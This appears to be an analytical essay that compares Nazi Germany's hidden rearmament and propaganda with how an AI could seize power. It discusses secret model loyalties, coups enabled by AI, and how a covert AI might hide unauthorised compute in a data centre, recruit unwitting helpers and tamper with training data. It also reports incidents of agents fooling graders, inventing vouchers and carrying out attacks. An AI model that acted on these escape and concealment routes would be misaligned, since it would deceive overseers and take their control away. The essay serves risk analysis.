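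They did not try. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, mocked them in a text in the German Propaganda Archive: "They complained about the introduction of universal military service, but did nothing." The only compromise he mentioned was a naval agreement with Britain.

In April 1940 Goebbels spoke more frankly to German journalists in private. He said that France should have acted as soon as Hitler became chancellor in 1933, because *Mein Kampf* had set out what he wanted. He said Germany's enemies had left it alone while it was weak and gone to war only once it was well armed. Goebbels was boasting with hindsight and ignored France's reasons for holding back, but his account matches the warning Hitler gave his commanders in 1933.

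### One message for two audiences

After March 1935, Hitler mainly had to hide his intentions. His public assurances and what he said or did in private were sometimes only days apart.

| Period | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| May 1935 | 21 May: "Germany needs peace and desires peace" | The same day: a secret law to prepare for war |
| September 1938 | 26 September: he had no further interest in the Czech state | He later told commanders that he had never meant to stop at the Sudetenland |
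| November 1938 | 6 November: Germany was arming because he loved peace | 10 November: the press had to prepare the public for the use of force |
| Early 1939 | 30 January: he wanted only colonies from Britain and France, which was no cause for war | 10 February: the steps since 1933 had followed an existing plan |

The law of May 1935 mentioned in PHDN's Nuremberg documents was part of Schacht's work to prepare the economy for war. Hitler's remark that the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, was "only a partial solution" comes from a speech that prosecutors read out in PHDN's *26 Nov. 45* (1945). He said this after he had taken the rest of the Czech lands, so it is weaker evidence of what he intended in September 1938 than a note from that month would be.

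*Hitlers Interviews* (Hachmeister 2024) describes how Hitler used interviews with foreign journalists to spread whatever tactical lies he thought important at the time. But he could not be sure how foreign newspapers would present the interviews. He also insisted on repeating the main points of Nazi ideology, which dated from 1920, so the interviews contained some of his real beliefs as well as the lies.

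Some foreigners helped with the reassurance. On 6 September 1938 the British ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, wrote in a letter included in The National Archives' *Chamberlain and Hitler 1938* that he wished *The Times* and other newspapers would "write up Hitler as an apostle of Peace". Three weeks later Britain and France agreed at Munich to give Germany the Sudetenland.

### What Hitler told the press in secret

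On 6 November 1938 Hitler told a party rally in Weimar that he had armed Germany "because I love peace". A news agency cabled the speech to New Zealand, where a newspaper reported it (Papers Past, *Germany's Lawful Rights*). Four days later, in Munich, he told a closed gathering of German journalists and publishers why he talked this way.

Treue (1958) published the text of that speech in *Rede Hitlers vor der deutschen Presse (10. November 1938)*. Hitler said that circumstances had forced him to speak for years almost entirely about peace, because this was the only way for Germany to regain its freedom of action and rearm. But he said this propaganda could also convince Germans that the regime wanted peace at any price, which would leave them unready for war. The press therefore had to change their minds gradually, by presenting events abroad so that people would call for force themselves.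 Michigan State University holds a four-minute recording, *Speech to Nazi Press Corps* (1938), in which Hitler stresses the need to prepare the public for force.

The regime had the means to attempt this. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Joseph Goebbels Speaks to the Editors-in-Chief of the German Press (1940)*, the propaganda ministry controlled the content and style of newspapers through daily press conferences, and journalists who disobeyed risked losing their profession. But the same control had created the problem. In a statement reproduced by the German Propaganda Archive, Hitler claimed to have removed all hatred of the French from the German press. This reassured France but also deprived Germans of material that could have prepared them to fight the French.

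The two aims still conflicted in January 1939, when Hitler tried to serve both in one speech. Propaganda at the time had to prepare Germans for war while assuring other countries that Germany was peaceful, as German History in Documents and Images' *Auszüge aus Hitlers Ansprache vor dem „Ersten Großdeutschen Reichstag“ (30. Januar 1939)* explains.

It is hard to say how much of the public's reluctance to go to war came from Hitler's propaganda. Two million Germans had died in the last war, as he reminded people, and many families would have feared another without reading a newspaper. The historian Peukert (1989) quotes mid-1930s reports by the Gestapo, the secret police. The Düsseldorf office described so much secret talk about war that it saw "the first stages of a war psychosis". Food shortages and higher prices also led more people to complain in semi-public places.

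Even the government had trouble finding out what people thought. Urbach notes in *'England is pro-Hitler'*, a study of German opinion during the Czechoslovak crisis, that people in a dictatorship censor themselves in every letter and conversation. Hitler's complaint to the press is therefore good evidence of the effect he thought his propaganda had, but weaker evidence that it had that effect.

### What needing a population costs a concealer

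Hitler had to give Germans a reason for rearming, and foreigners could read it too. A false reason could mislead foreigners, as it seems to have misled Henderson, but a leader who builds a mass movement also has to publish some of his real reasons. Hitler had won followers partly by writing and speaking about what he wanted. As Goebbels pointed out, foreign governments could have read *Mein Kampf* in 1933. An actor that recruits nobody does not need to write such a book.

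If people at home believe a false reason, the leader also has to change their minds before acting, which takes time and requires new propaganda that foreigners may notice. In Hitler's case the delay was short, because Germany invaded Poland less than ten months after his speech to the press, whether or not the public was ready.

People can also refuse. General Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's general staff, opposed the plan to attack Czechoslovakia and resigned in August 1938. He had urged other senior generals to resign with him, but they did not. His failure suggests that the ability to refuse is a weak check when the first person to refuse has to act alone.

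Having to persuade a population can also make a leader's lie more believable. In January 1935 Hitler asked whether a leader could spend ten years preaching peace to his people and then take them into a war without warning. The argument is reasonable, because a leader who plans a war has a reason to avoid peace propaganda if it makes the war harder to start.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a leader is planning war. Suppose also that peaceful leaders always preach peace, but only 60 percent of leaders planning war do, because it hurts them at home. After hearing the leader preach peace, the observer should lower the estimate to about 38 percent. If preaching peace did not hurt leaders planning war, every leader would do it, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

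Hitler was willing to give assurances of peace even if they made Germans less willing to fight, and his complaint in November 1938 shows that he thought they had. When an AI assures its overseers of its good intentions, the assurance does not normally make its other instances any less willing to act. Overseers therefore have less reason to believe it. This may not hold if developers train later models on such statements and the models come to mean them.

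### Replacing the people who could refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. All of these people can refuse an order, strike or warn someone. If AI systems and robots could do their jobs, one person or a small group might take power without anyone else's support.

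Recruiting people is also one of the riskiest parts of a plot. Suppose a plotter has to approach 50 officers, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach. The chance that nobody reports it is about 8 percent, compared with 77 percent for five officers. A plotter whose AI systems already control the weapons may not have to approach any officers.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might insist that military AI systems obey his orders, and get his way because a war seems close and the systems are needed quickly. A company executive might give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users but really serve the executive. Someone with far better AI than anyone else might break into military systems, or use it to design and build weapons in secret. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions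 that could keep other forces from intervening, so the plotter would not need the entire army.

The secret loyalty could spread through AI development itself. An executive first replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, including the systems the company eventually sells to the armed forces. The decisive tampering may have happened years before that sale, when no human was left in the company to notice it.

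All this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published the paper. Most of the scenarios also assume that governments and armies have given AI important jobs. According to the paper, developers at the time could train a model only in basic deception that was easy to discover, and they would have found it very hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

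Davidson and colleagues call people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history, but it did not stop Germany from going to war in 1939, so replacing people with AI might remove less protection than that description suggests. In principle, AI soldiers trained to refuse illegal orders could be a stronger check than frightened conscripts. But armies may be unwilling to let a machine decide that an order is illegal when a general insists it is not. Davidson and colleagues say that someone could use AI to seize power in a democracy or an autocracy. Mature democracies may have more protection to lose, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, which makes military coups rare.

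### What an AI acting for itself would still need

Forethought's plotters are human. An AI acting on its own goals would need even fewer people, since it would not have to serve a human leader. Davidson and colleagues mention that people might stage a coup using a deceptively misaligned AI, one that hides goals its developers did not intend. The coup might succeed until the AI took power from them. Before that, the plotters would have their own reasons to hide the AI's preparations and supply it with equipment.

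Without such help, the AI would face a version of the mobilization problem. It runs on chips that someone owns and electricity that someone pays for. If a covert group of instances needed 10,000 chips, each using one kilowatt including cooling, it would draw 10 megawatts, more than 30 times the power of the centrifuge plant that the National Academies considered easy to hide. If the AI had to build its own data centre, outsiders could see the building, the chip orders and the grid connection.

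But the AI might not have to build anything. In a data centre with a million such chips, the 10 megawatts would be 1 percent of the total, and satellite images could not show which chips were doing unauthorised work. Whoever assigns work to the chips would be more likely to notice. A 1 percent loss of capacity might pass for waste or a software fault, but a 20 percent loss would slow the service for customers and lead someone to ask where the capacity had gone. Growth would therefore tend to expose the AI, as it exposed German rearmament, but the evidence would be in the data centre's usage records.

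A small share of computing power could still support a very large workforce. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of a model as capable as a human expert, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain. One-thousandth of a billion copies would be a million, about 15 times the highest estimate for the staff of the Soviet germ weapons program, and they would not need housing or food.

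Money would be harder to hide than computing power. To rent chips from another company, the AI would need accounts, and most banks and suppliers ask for the name of a person or business. Schacht could issue billions in disguised debt because the state backed the bills and he ran the central bank. An AI has neither advantage, so it would have to steal money, earn it under a false identity or find a person to hold the accounts. Each of these would leave records with outsiders, as GEFU's transfers to Moscow did.

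An AI may also need people for in-person work, such as installing equipment, signing contracts or meeting officials. It could pay them and give each a plausible story about a small job, without persuading them of a cause, much as Soviet planners issued skis to troops bound for Cuba to disguise their destination. An AI might need only a few dozen helpers who knew very little, while the German government had to give a reason to tens of millions of people.

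Even so, anyone it approached could refuse or report it. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the GitHub maintainer rejected the agent's code twice, even though the agent had invented other people to vouch for it.

Robots could eventually replace the helpers. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make enough of them. But the factories would have a large physical footprint, and an AI that needed them would have to wait until someone built them for ordinary reasons. According to Forethought's paper, competition will probably provide such a reason, because companies and armies that automate would gain an advantage over those that don't. If that is right, the AI would not have to mobilize anything and could wait while governments openly built and paid for the machines it needed.

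### A plan with no critics

A population can also catch mistakes. Someone who has to persuade generals, bankers and voters hears at least some of their objections. Secrecy leaves fewer people able to object, which is partly why Captain Lohmann put naval money into a bacon company. An AI that had nobody to persuade would also miss the objections that remain under secrecy.

Copies of the AI could check each other's plans, but they may miss the same flaws. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw. If ten reviewers judge independently, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one notices it. If they are copies that would all notice it or all miss it, the chance is still 30 percent.

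The OpenAI agents of July 2026 made a mistake of this kind when they worked to fool a grader that did not exist. Open discussion on their message board did not correct the belief. More agents of the same kind might not have helped either, because they had all read the same paper about the test.

Copies can be better at catching mistakes that come from an instance's situation than mistakes that come from its training. An instance of Mythos 5 that was carrying out an attack kept explaining away evidence that its target was real, while fresh copies recognised most of that evidence. A covert AI could therefore have fresh copies review its plan. But they would need a description of the plan, which would be another record for a monitor to find. The review might also leave the AI with a copy that knew about the plan and opposed it.

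Secrecy may therefore limit how well an AI can prepare, even if it is more capable than any one human. How much this matters depends on how often plans fail because of problems that the same mind would not have found by thinking longer. Having critics also doesn't guarantee that a planner will listen to them. Hitler heard objections from experts such as Beck and overruled them.

### Whether many instances make one actor

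The idea that an AI needs no population assumes its instances already want the same thing. They share weights, but they can behave differently depending on what each has read. For example, a warning in Mythos 5's notes about harm to real people made it much less likely to begin the GitHub attack.

An instance can change its behavior with circumstances and still follow a single plan, just as a burglar who leaves when a police car passes still intends to steal. A better test is whether it changes course because of something that should be irrelevant to its goal. Anthropic's reminder of which systems were allowed was far more likely to stop Mythos 5 when given just before a harmful act than when given three turns earlier. The information was the same both times, so a model following one consistent plan should have reacted in about the same way.

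This evidence comes from one model pursuing assigned tasks. It doesn't rule out a future model that has more stable goals, or one that behaves inconsistently only in small matters. But it does mean that it isn't yet safe to treat "the model" as a single decision-maker, and that someone who has questioned one instance may know less about the others than they would expect from the shared weights.

How much such variation would hurt an AI's plan depends on how the plan uses its instances. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 went ahead with the GitHub attack 83 percent of the time. Suppose a plan has 20 jobs, each for a different instance, and each instance independently has an 83 percent chance of cooperating. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 2 percent. If each job has three instances available and needs only one of them to cooperate, the chance that every job gets done is about 91 percent.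 The attack on Hugging Face was closer to the second case, because agents could take over from others and the attack did not need all of them. Spare instances also add risk, because any that decline could warn someone.

An AI with uncertain support among its instances could try to win them over. The July agents did this on their message board when they urged a hesitant volunteer to keep its promise, and investigators later read the messages. The instances of such an AI are a population it has to persuade, and its propaganda has to pass through computers that belong to the people it is hiding from. Only an AI whose instances would all reach the same decision without being told could avoid having to persuade them.

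An AI could make its instances more alike by influencing how developers train the next model. Forethought's account of secret loyalties describes an executive ordering this, but an AI that does AI research might do it itself by adding training examples that favour its own goals. An executive could test the results until they were reliable, while an AI working in secret would have to run those tests on a company's computers without anyone asking what they were for. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine a model's training data and training code as well as the finished model. The AI might have altered those records, so the auditors would also need copies that it could not change.
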